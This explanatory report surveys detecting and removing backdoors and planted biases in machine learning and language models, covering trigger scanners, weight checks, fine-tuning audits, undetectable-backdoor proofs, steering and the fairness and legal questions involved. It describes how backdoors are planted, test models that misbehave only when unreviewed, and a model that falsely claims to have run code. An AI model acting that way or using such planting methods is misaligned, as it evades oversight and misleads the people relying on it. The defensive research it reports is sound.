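1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text the model produces under 510 different generation settings. This text often includes poisoned training examples.
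2. It finds fragments that recur in the text.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answer differs from its normal one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

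The scanner missed backdoors mainly because it did not isolate the trigger from the collected text or because the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. The scanner often did not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it could also activate the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the original.

A rival method called BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a particular continuation. Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT detected 77% of their backdoored Llama 3.1 models, compared with 83% for their own scanner. BAIT's developers and Microsoft's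 team each reported better results for their own method, using different test models.

Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed triggers and fixed responses, and Microsoft warns that it may miss triggers planted as ownership marks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that topic triggers leave much weaker traces than fixed ones, although the paper did not test the full scanner.

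The scanner would probably also need a different test in its fourth step to detect a political slant. Placing a politician's name before an unrelated question might not change the answer at all, and the slanted answers would vary from one question to the next.

### Checking add-on weights

People often customise a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can share separately from the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that these adapters need their own checks, because a backdoor can spread as people reuse them. Its method calculates a few statistics from an adapter's weights, without running the model, and flags adapters with unusual values. One of these statistics measures how much of the weights a few dominant patterns account for.

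*Weight Space Detection* reports 97% accuracy and a false alarm rate below 2% in a test on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a small Llama model. If these figures cover all 500 adapters, the method made about 15 mistakes. Fewer than eight were false alarms, so it missed at least about seven poisoned adapters.

When backdoors are rare, even a method with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned. A method that found 93 of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones would produce about 2,090 alarms, of which only about 4% would be correct. It would be more useful for choosing which adapters to examine further than for deciding which to ban.

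*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage check of adapters before they are deployed.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models and scored how well the teams' software told the two apart. Reese and colleagues conclude that the most successful approaches were trigger reconstruction and statistical analysis of the weights. The table compares one weight-based method with the best reported trigger reconstruction result in five rounds. AUROC here is the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one.

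| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigating a simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigating a randomised version of the game, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is fast, but the detector first has to learn from similar models known to be clean or backdoored. Weight analysis became less effective as models grew, and the same method fell from near-perfect in one object-detection round to little better than guessing in another. Trigger reconstruction was more consistent, but it requires much more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

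The programme's final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem, even though four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in a round on language models. The backdoors in that round had fixed triggers and fixed responses that worked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried the four teams' best detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, performance fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. The language model result suggests that political slants may be hard to detect, since they may affect only some answers.

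False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, often because clean models contained the "natural trojans" described earlier. In a fairness audit, such a false alarm may still reveal a real problem, because an accidental shortcut can harm people as much as a planted one.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November 2026, describes a way to test a model for a hidden behaviour by training it further. The method is based on the idea that a model learns to show a behaviour openly more easily if it already has that behaviour in some hidden situation. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour but does not need to know the situation.

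The auditor collects a few hundred obvious examples and trains the model on them briefly, typically for 100 steps. Only a random share of the trainable weights can change, usually between 3% and 25%. Another model then grades how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new questions. The auditor repeats the training with all the trainable weights free to change and calculates

recovered share = score with few weights free / score with all weights free

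If the scores are 48 and 75, for example, the recovered share is 0.64. The auditor compares this with results from the same test on a model believed not to have the behaviour, or from tests of other behaviours on the audited model. The share of free weights matters because a model with too few learns nothing, while a model with too many learns the behaviour whether or not it had it before.

The researchers first made five test models from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Each had one hidden behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning or leaving out obvious risks, which appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody reviewed the answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from matching controls without the behaviour. With 5% of the weights free, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls.

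The researchers then tested every combination of the five models and five behaviours, without using the controls. Four of the models readily learned their own hidden behaviour but not the others. All five models, including the one already trained to leave tasks unfinished, struggled to learn that behaviour, so slow learning does not prove that a behaviour is absent.

The next test used seven AuditBench models with known hidden behaviours, this time based on Qwen3-14B. The training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For instance, when the hidden behaviour was scepticism of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and supported rapid deployment. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10–20% of the adapter weights free. The researchers chose these seven partly because their behaviours were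 clearly visible compared with the original, so the result may not apply to subtler ones.

The method also detected behaviours that nobody had planted for the experiment. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes expresses distress in long conversations. With 15–25% of the adapter weights free, it learned to do so openly, while two comparison models had a lower recovered share. In a separate comparison of behaviours, Gemma could learn to express distress with 5% of the weights free, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds. An auditor would therefore have to try several percentages of free weights.

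Another test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The researchers' ordinary test prompts had not revealed this, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. With 5% of the adapter weights free, the recovered share was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The earlier search had found no prompts that caused either of the last two. However, safety training may make a model especially resistant to learning them, so the hidden behaviour may explain only part of the difference.

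The auditor has to guess the behaviour before testing for it, and a positive result does not show what triggers the behaviour. The researchers did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that is not there, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

To test a model for a suspected bias against group B, an auditor could train one copy on examples that treat group B harshly and another on equivalent examples about group A. If the first copy learned much faster, the model might have a hidden bias. Apart from the group, the two sets of examples would be equally difficult, which would avoid the problem in the Qwen comparison. The published experiments did not include this test. An accidental bias could also produce the same result as a planted one.

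## Limits of detection, removal and proof of intent

Every test described so far misses some planted behaviours. Better tests would catch more, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell approvals, and a broker with the key could get one group's applications refused.

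### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. This is called computational indistinguishability. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Trying every possible key is not efficient, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys.

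The paper contains two separate results, which differ in what the tester can see:

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester has all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
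| What one altered input reveals | Nothing that helps make another | How to alter any other input |

The first result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The backdoored model treats each input as a message with a possible signature. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature by accident.

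An auditor would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. Common signature schemes are designed to make this take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or some 10²² years at a billion steps per second. Reading the model's weights would not help the auditor find a working input, but it might reveal the routine that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that routine.

The second result covers auditors who can read everything, including the training data. In one of the two kinds of network, called Random Fourier Features, training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the random first layer unchanged. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws the first layer's numbers from a source with a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would mean solving a problem about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, that cryptographers believe is hard even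 for quantum computers. The proof for the other kind of network relies on the difficulty of finding a small group of tightly connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

### What the theorems do not cover

Current language models are much deeper than the networks in the second result, and training changes all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive such training.

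The theorems also don't show that the cruder backdoors researchers plant with poisoned data are undetectable. According to the 2022 paper, such backdoors are probably detectable in principle, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces, but existing tools often fail. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection methods on a range of backdoored language models and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Better tools might reveal it, but no improvement in testing would expose a signature-based backdoor to someone who can only query the model.

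A bias that appears on ordinary inputs cannot be undetectable in the cryptographic sense, which requires that no efficient test can reveal it. If a chatbot criticises a politician whenever users mention them, asking about that politician is an efficient test, even if no auditor thinks of it. An efficient test also exists for a lending model that marks down everyone in group B.

Some narrow guarantees are possible. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* presents software that analyses a model's computation graph and can prove that requests from different users do not affect one another when processed together. Such a proof rules out one type of backdoor, but it would not show that the model treats groups equally.

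### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses handwashing to explain how a defender could remove an undetectable backdoor. Washing your hands removes germs you cannot see, and does no harm if there are none. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which rules out finding the backdoor but not removing it.

The idea comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three results:

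- 17 + 60 = 77
- 25 − 60 = 65 (the last two digits of −35 + 100)
- 77 + 65 = 42 (the last two digits of 142)

All three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). After many repetitions with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong when given that sum directly.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear formula. To get a safe prediction for one applicant, software generates two random applicants who lie on a straight line with the real one, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two predictions to the real applicant. It repeats this and takes the median. The software never runs the model on the real applicant, so a corrupted prediction for that applicant has no effect. The method needs no new data, and the number of model runs does not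 grow with the number of inputs.

The basic method makes predictions less accurate. With 20 inputs, it guarantees a prediction within $400 only if the original model is within $1 in nearly all cases. A refined version loses less accuracy and prevents the attacker from consistently pushing one person's prediction up or down, provided the errors in the true data are not malicious.

Another method produces a whole clean model, but only for yes-or-no inputs and simple rules, such as small decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their effects from fresh data.

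These guarantees depend on several conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check cheaply with a random sample.
- The true answers must follow a simple rule of a known type, and the attacker must not control them.
- The inputs must follow a known distribution. The linear method assumes that they are spread evenly over a range, which real loan applicants are not.
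- The cleaning must cost less than training a new model, or there is no reason to do it.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. It seems hard to apply to a chatbot's political answers, which no simple formula describes. It also would not correct unfairness in what the defender accepts as true. If the "true" labels are a bank's biased past decisions, the cleaned model will reproduce them.

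### Pruning, further training and steering

Practical methods lack such guarantees but work on much larger models. Pruning removes or switches off parts of a network. The Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a related method for models whose owners do not know the trigger and have no clean copy. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different known backdoor in each and looks for internal components that all the backdoors use. The defender then suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model on normal tasks to restore its quality. Another method in the article removes suspicious directions from a model's add-on weights without retraining, and reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

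Further training can also overwrite a backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a two-step version of this on Qwen3-8B. They first planted a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in a model that already had an unknown one. They then trained the model to respond harmlessly to the known trigger, aiming to remove both backdoors.

Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived, worked less often or began to produce the second backdoor's response. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 tests where the model was trained simply to complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it was trained to point out the known trigger and refuse the harmful action. When the researchers had planted up to four backdoors together, the first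 step erased only about 36% of them.

The planted responses were actions such as transferring money or deleting a file, so the results may not apply to slanted written answers. However, some of the triggers, such as the language or location of a request, are relevant to group bias because they can stand in for nationality or ethnicity.

Removing a behaviour may leave the mechanism that produced it in place. Huang and colleagues found signs in one model's internal activity that it still detected the old trigger after treatment. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they studied for making models forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

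Further training does not always weaken a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that later training on clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour that was barely visible before. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that standard further training has no effect on it. An owner would probably notice, because the network could not learn anything new.

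Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs, pushing them in one direction without changing the weights. *Ghost Hunt*, published by Harabor, Ye and colleagues on 24 November 2026, tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. One direction came from the questions used to build Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, which had detected triggered inputs almost perfectly. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models.

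A direction based on the actual trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger would have easier options. The probe-based direction failed, which fits the earlier finding that features that reveal a triggered input do not necessarily control the response. Steering did shrink racial and gender gaps in the hiring tests described earlier, where the researchers knew which groups to compare. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

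Further training has the best published results of the three against unknown triggers, though nobody has compared them on the same models. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as a model writes, removed political slants almost completely but needs a trusted second model. A defender who does not know the trigger has no direct way to confirm that any of these treatments worked, and researchers can do so only because they planted the backdoor themselves.

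### What records can establish

When testing cannot show whether someone tampered with a model, records of how it was made sometimes can. The table shows what each kind of record can and cannot establish.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data and weights | Nobody has changed the file since a named party signed it | Whether the file was already poisoned |
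| Training logs | Which data, code and settings staff recorded, and who started each run | Whether the logs are complete and honest |
| Reproducible training | The declared data, code and random numbers produce this model | Whether those ingredients were sound |
| Controlled suppliers | Who was in a position to make a change | Whether one of them did |

Suppose a bank digitally signs its loan records before sending them to a contractor. If the contractor's training file doesn't match the signature, someone changed the file after it left the bank, and comparing the two versions shows which labels changed. If a bank employee changed the labels before signing, the signature will still be valid, and only the original payment records will reveal the change.

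Reproducing a training run takes about as much computation as the original. It can also be difficult to match the original result exactly, because rounding differs slightly between computers. In principle, a supplier could instead give the customer a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself.

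The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the attacker changes only these in the second result. The customer could supply them, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. These measures don't help much when the customer is also paying for the supplier's expertise and cannot say what the correct training program would be.

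Signatures and supplier controls apply both to the poisoned datasets and to the saved models that Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warn about. *Lazare, veni foras*, a separate paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues from November 2026, advises organisations to treat weights like code, audit them before deployment and watch for later updates. Its automated checks ran without a clean model for comparison and flagged 91.4% of tampered models, but also 9.7% of clean ones. A signature check would catch any edit made after signing, with practically no false alarms.

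Outsiders rarely have access to all these records. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that companies often release a model's weights but keep its full training data private. A journalist or customer can then test how the model behaves, but can seldom trace that behaviour to its source.

### Proving that someone meant it

A test can show that a model treats group B worse, by how much and under what conditions. It cannot show that anyone wanted this. Several innocent processes produce behaviour that looks planted:

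- **Inheritance from another model.** Developers often train one model on another's answers. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, cite evidence that political censorship can pass from the first model to the second even after developers filter out the obvious examples. They also report a method that can identify a planted trait from the training data.
- **A badly chosen reward.** Lai and colleagues mention OpenAI's "goblin" episode, in which the company traced a deployed model's odd behaviour to a reward signal that nobody had noticed during training.
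- **An engineering shortcut.** The software that looks for leaks between users' requests found them in more than 200 public models. An attacker could build such a leak on purpose, but these were side effects of a method for making models run more efficiently.
- **Safety work.** Shone and Dunlap found that some methods for forgetting dangerous knowledge work through mechanisms like those of a backdoor, so finding such a mechanism does not prove malice.

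A pattern in a model's behavior is stronger evidence of intent when it is narrow and has no other plausible explanation. If a face-recognition system works for almost everyone but nearly always fails on one politician, the failure is hard to explain as an accident. A hiring model's mild preference for men is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned it from much of its training data.

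Suppose an investigator thinks that 1 in 100 suspicious cases involves deliberate planting, and finds a pattern that is 50 times as likely to arise from planting as from accident. The odds of planting rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of only 34%. If the investigator also finds altered data that is 20 times as likely with planting as without it, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 1,000:99, or 91%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an investigator should look for a second kind of evidence even when the pattern is striking.

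Altered data can provide evidence of intent. For example, 20 repaid loans might be labelled "default", with all 20 borrowers belonging to group B, which makes up a fifth of borrowers. If the labels were random typing errors, the chance that all 20 would fall on group B would be 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. But a faulty import from a single branch could produce the same result if that branch served mostly group B. An investigator would therefore need to know who changed the labels, when, and whether the same fault affected other records.

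A written instruction is more direct evidence of intent, because it can state its purpose. Grok's system prompt showed that someone had deliberately steered its answers about South Africa, but not that xAI's management approved, and the company called the change unauthorised. The history of a program's code can link a change to an account and a time, and sometimes includes the programmer's stated reason. Shared accounts and edited histories weaken that link, so investigators may also need emails or testimony from the people involved. A model's own confession cannot replace such evidence, because in the auditing experiments described earlier, a tool meant to make models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have.

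Investigators also have to establish intent, because someone may have deliberately changed a model without wanting the harm that followed. This is one possible explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code. Evidence that a company trained its model to give approved political answers would prove that it planted a political slant, but not that it meant to sabotage software for Tibet. A company might also discover an accidental bias and decide to keep it. That decision would leave no trace in the weights, but there might be a record of it in meeting minutes or a message rejecting a fix.

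## When favouring a group is fair, and what the law allows

Proof that someone planted a preference on purpose does not settle whether they were wrong to do it, because that also depends on their aim and on whether they kept it secret. A lender that secretly marks down applicants from group B and an employer that openly lowers the cut-off score for group B have both planted a bias, but few people would judge them alike.

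### The case for correction

A rule that ignores race can still carry past discrimination forward. From the 1930s, US banks and federal housing agencies refused mortgages in many Black districts. Families who could not buy a home had less to leave to their grandchildren, and a modern credit model that rewards savings and home ownership will give those grandchildren lower scores. This can happen even though the model treats people with the same finances alike and even if nobody involved today is prejudiced. If the low scores then prevent the grandchildren from buying homes, the gap passes to another generation. Supporters of correction conclude that keeping a neutral rule is also a choice, and one that predictably disadvantages some people.

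They add that every design favours someone. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers had to choose something to predict, and any choice would have helped some patients at the expense of others.

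Illness is a better target than cost because the programme exists to help ill people, whichever group gains from the change. This example therefore doesn't justify adding points to a patient's score for being Black.

### The case against

The main objection is that people should be judged as individuals. When the employer described earlier changed its cut-offs, ten applicants from group A missed out on jobs, although they had done nothing wrong. The ten from group B who replaced them had not necessarily suffered any discrimination.

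Group labels are also crude, since a label such as "Asian" covers children of both refugees and surgeons. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, quotes a judge's remark that one US programme presumed Oprah Winfrey to be disadvantaged while excluding poorer Americans. And corrections can go too far, as when Google's image generator drew Black Nazi soldiers.

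One reply is that every statistical model judges people by what others like them have done. A lender that refuses someone for a short credit history also treats that person as a member of a group. Using family wealth instead of race would identify poverty more precisely but would miss discrimination that affects rich and poor alike, such as an employer's reaction to a name on a CV.

The objection to favouring a group is weakest when a score underestimates that group. Correcting such a score makes it a better guide to each individual, and the people who lose a place had it only because of the error. If the score is accurate and the gap comes from past injustice, adjusting it transfers opportunities from one group to another. That may still be justified, but it harms the people who lose out. In lending, it also harms some of the people it is meant to help, because a borrower who defaults is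 often worse off than one who was refused.

### Why fairness measures conflict

People who agree that a model should be fair may still want incompatible things from it. Suppose a lender assesses 500 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 300 in group A but only 100 in group B would repay. The table shows three ways to treat group B "the same" as group A.

| | Group A | B, same error rates | B, equally reliable approvals | B, same approval rate |
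|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 270 of 300 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 | 7 of 400 | 190 of 400 |
| Share of applicants approved | 58% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| Share of approved who repay | 93% | 69% | 93% | 34% |

If the lender's error rates are the same for both groups, the equalized odds gap is 0, but approved borrowers in group B are much less likely to repay than those in group A. To make approvals equally reliable, the lender would have to approve under 2% of group B's bad borrowers, compared with 10% of group A's. If it approves the same share of each group, most of its loans to group B fail, even if it identifies every good borrower.

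The conflict follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of a group who would repay, the share of approved applicants who repay is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. If two groups have the same TPR and TNR but different values of p, the result must differ, unless the model approves no bad borrowers at all. Chouldechova and a team led by Kleinberg published proofs of this kind of conflict in 2016 and 2017.

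Their work followed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races. Both claims could be true. Which kind of equality mattered more depends on which error does the greater harm and who should bear it, so more data or a better audit would not have settled the dispute.

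### Why concealment is a separate wrong

Suppose a bank believes that its model underestimates group B and secretly adds 20 points to the score of everyone in that group. If the bank is mistaken, it will refuse sound borrowers in group A and lend to people in group B who cannot repay. Even if the bank means well, keeping the adjustment secret prevents critics from asking for the evidence, refused applicants from complaining about it and courts from deciding whether it is lawful.

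A hidden backdoor is worse than a hidden adjustment, because whoever holds the trigger can decide case by case who benefits. Someone who planted a backdoor to help a disadvantaged group could later sell the trigger to a broker or use it to help friends.

Disclosing a preference may lead applicants to misstate their group to gain points, and colleagues to assume that everyone in group B was hired on a lower standard. These risks are reasons to disclose carefully, for example by publishing the preference's existence, size and purpose but not the full scoring formula. They don't justify hiding the preference, though disclosure alone doesn't make an unfair preference fair.

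### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and masking

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants.

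Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The single cut-off used by the employer described earlier gave a ratio of 0.5, well below that threshold. The employer could still defend the cut-off as job-related and necessary for the business, unless it had refused an equally effective method that harmed the group less. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but workers can still sue because Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into employment law in 1991.

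In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) use "masking" to mean deliberate discrimination disguised as ordinary data analysis. An employer who wants to exclude a group could train a model on a biased set of past decisions, or use only details that fail to distinguish the group's good applicants from its bad ones. Legally this is disparate treatment, so existing law already covers it, but it is hard to prove because the same choices could be honest mistakes.

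A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent, but it may fail against a model that predicts job performance well. A backdoor can therefore hide discrimination effectively. The employer can present an accurate validation study on applications without the trigger, and an applicant refused because of the trigger would need evidence from applications that contain it.

Good intentions do not exempt an employer from the ban on disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful without strong evidence that using the results would have exposed the city to a disparate-impact claim. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court confirmed that members of a majority group do not face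 a higher standard of proof.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores job applicants looks very much like such a test.

### Race-aware algorithms and the 2023 ruling

Before 2023, legal scholars disagreed about how much room this left for correcting a model by race. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concluded that both employment law and the Constitution left some room. Employment cases from 1979 and 1987 had allowed employers to use temporary, voluntary plans to correct marked imbalances in their workforces. In the 1987 case, a California county agency had promoted a woman who scored 73 in an interview over a man who scored 75.

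Ho and Xiang (2020) argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* that many technical fairness methods were legally risky because courts could treat them like racial preferences in university admissions. They saw a safer model in government contracting cases, where a public body could correct for discrimination it had helped cause. The size of the correction would have to match the evidence of harm, so a developer would need to estimate how much of a gap between groups came from discrimination.

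Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argued that not all such work is affirmative action. A developer who uses racial data to find that a model works badly for Black applicants, and then collects better data or predicts a better target, is removing an unfair disadvantage, and nobody has a right to be assessed by the flawed version. On this view, developers could correct the hospital software without a special justification, but would need one to add points by race.

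In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the programmes had goals too vague for a court to measure, counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes, and had no logical end point. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about the effect of race on their own life, if it shows something about that individual.

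The ruling makes it very hard for a public body to defend separate cut-offs by race. It concerned universities, not private employers, though Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that the laws governing the two use very similar words. Bent's argument is now weaker because it relied on older cases that the current Court might narrow. Kim's distinction has held up better, since the Court did not rule that measuring a racial gap is itself discrimination, though it has not approved race-aware model building either.

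### Colorado's 2024 law and its exemption

A lawsuit in Colorado could test some of these questions. The state's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

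The definition excluded systems used for the "sole purpose" of testing for discrimination, or of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The second exemption plainly covers a tool used to look for more applicants from an under-represented group. It probably does not cover a lower cut-off for one group, because it does not mention choosing among people who have already applied.

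xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. It made six claims, including that the law was vague, burdened trade between states and forced the company to change what Grok says. Its equal-protection claim relied heavily on the 2023 admissions ruling. According to xAI, the state had approved racial preferences without any findings about past discrimination, any definition of "diversity" or any end point. Developers could either keep their models neutral and risk penalties, or build in a preference and escape liability. xAI also warned that developers might overcorrect and cause the kind of discrimination the law was meant to prevent.

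The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its complaint, the department made two equal-protection arguments. It argued that companies facing liability for unequal results would adjust their systems by race and sex until the results matched, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). It also argued that the diversity exemption permitted discrimination against people outside the favoured groups.

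The incentive in the first argument is real, but accepting the argument would threaten disparate-impact law in general. In the New Haven case, Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. The Colorado law also required reasonable care rather than equal results, and a company might have met that standard by testing its model and improving its data.

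The argument about the exemption depends on reading it broadly. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) described it as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity, without mentioning that it covered only expanding a pool, such as a pool of applicants. xAI quotes the full wording in its complaint but treats it as protecting any "balancing" by race. A general chatbot such as Grok is unlikely to qualify, because expanding an applicant pool is not its sole purpose.

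### Colorado's response and the replacement law

Colorado has not answered these arguments in court. In April a spokesman for Attorney General Phil Weiser told reporters that the office would "do our talking in our court papers" (Miami Herald, 2026). The court record kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, last updated on 16 November, lists no answer to either complaint.

Instead, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case while legislators rewrote the law. In their motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the old law or a replacement until he had finished making the rules for it. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a pause, which also covers any replacement passed in that session. The state may not begin enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for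 an injunction. xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted to make that request.

The legislature then introduced a new bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and it was signed on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of such technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

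*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that a company refusing an applicant will have to explain in plain language what part the technology played in the decision. The applicant will also be able to ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could therefore get a wrongly recorded income corrected, but not a low score that a planted bias produced from accurate data.

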